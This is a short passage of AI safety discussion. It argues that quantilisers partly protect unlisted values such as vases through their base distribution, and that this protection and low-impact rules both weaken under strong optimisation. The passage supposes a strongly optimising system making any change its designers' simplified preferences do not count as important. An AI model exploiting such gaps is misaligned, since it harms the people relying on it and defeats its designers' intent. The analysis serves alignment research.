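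Quantilisers are a partial exception to Armstrong's claim. Their base distribution can protect the vases without anyone listing them, because people rarely smash vases. That protection weakens as q falls. A low-impact rule has a similar weakness under strong optimisation, because the system can still make any change that the designers' simplified preferences don't count as important.
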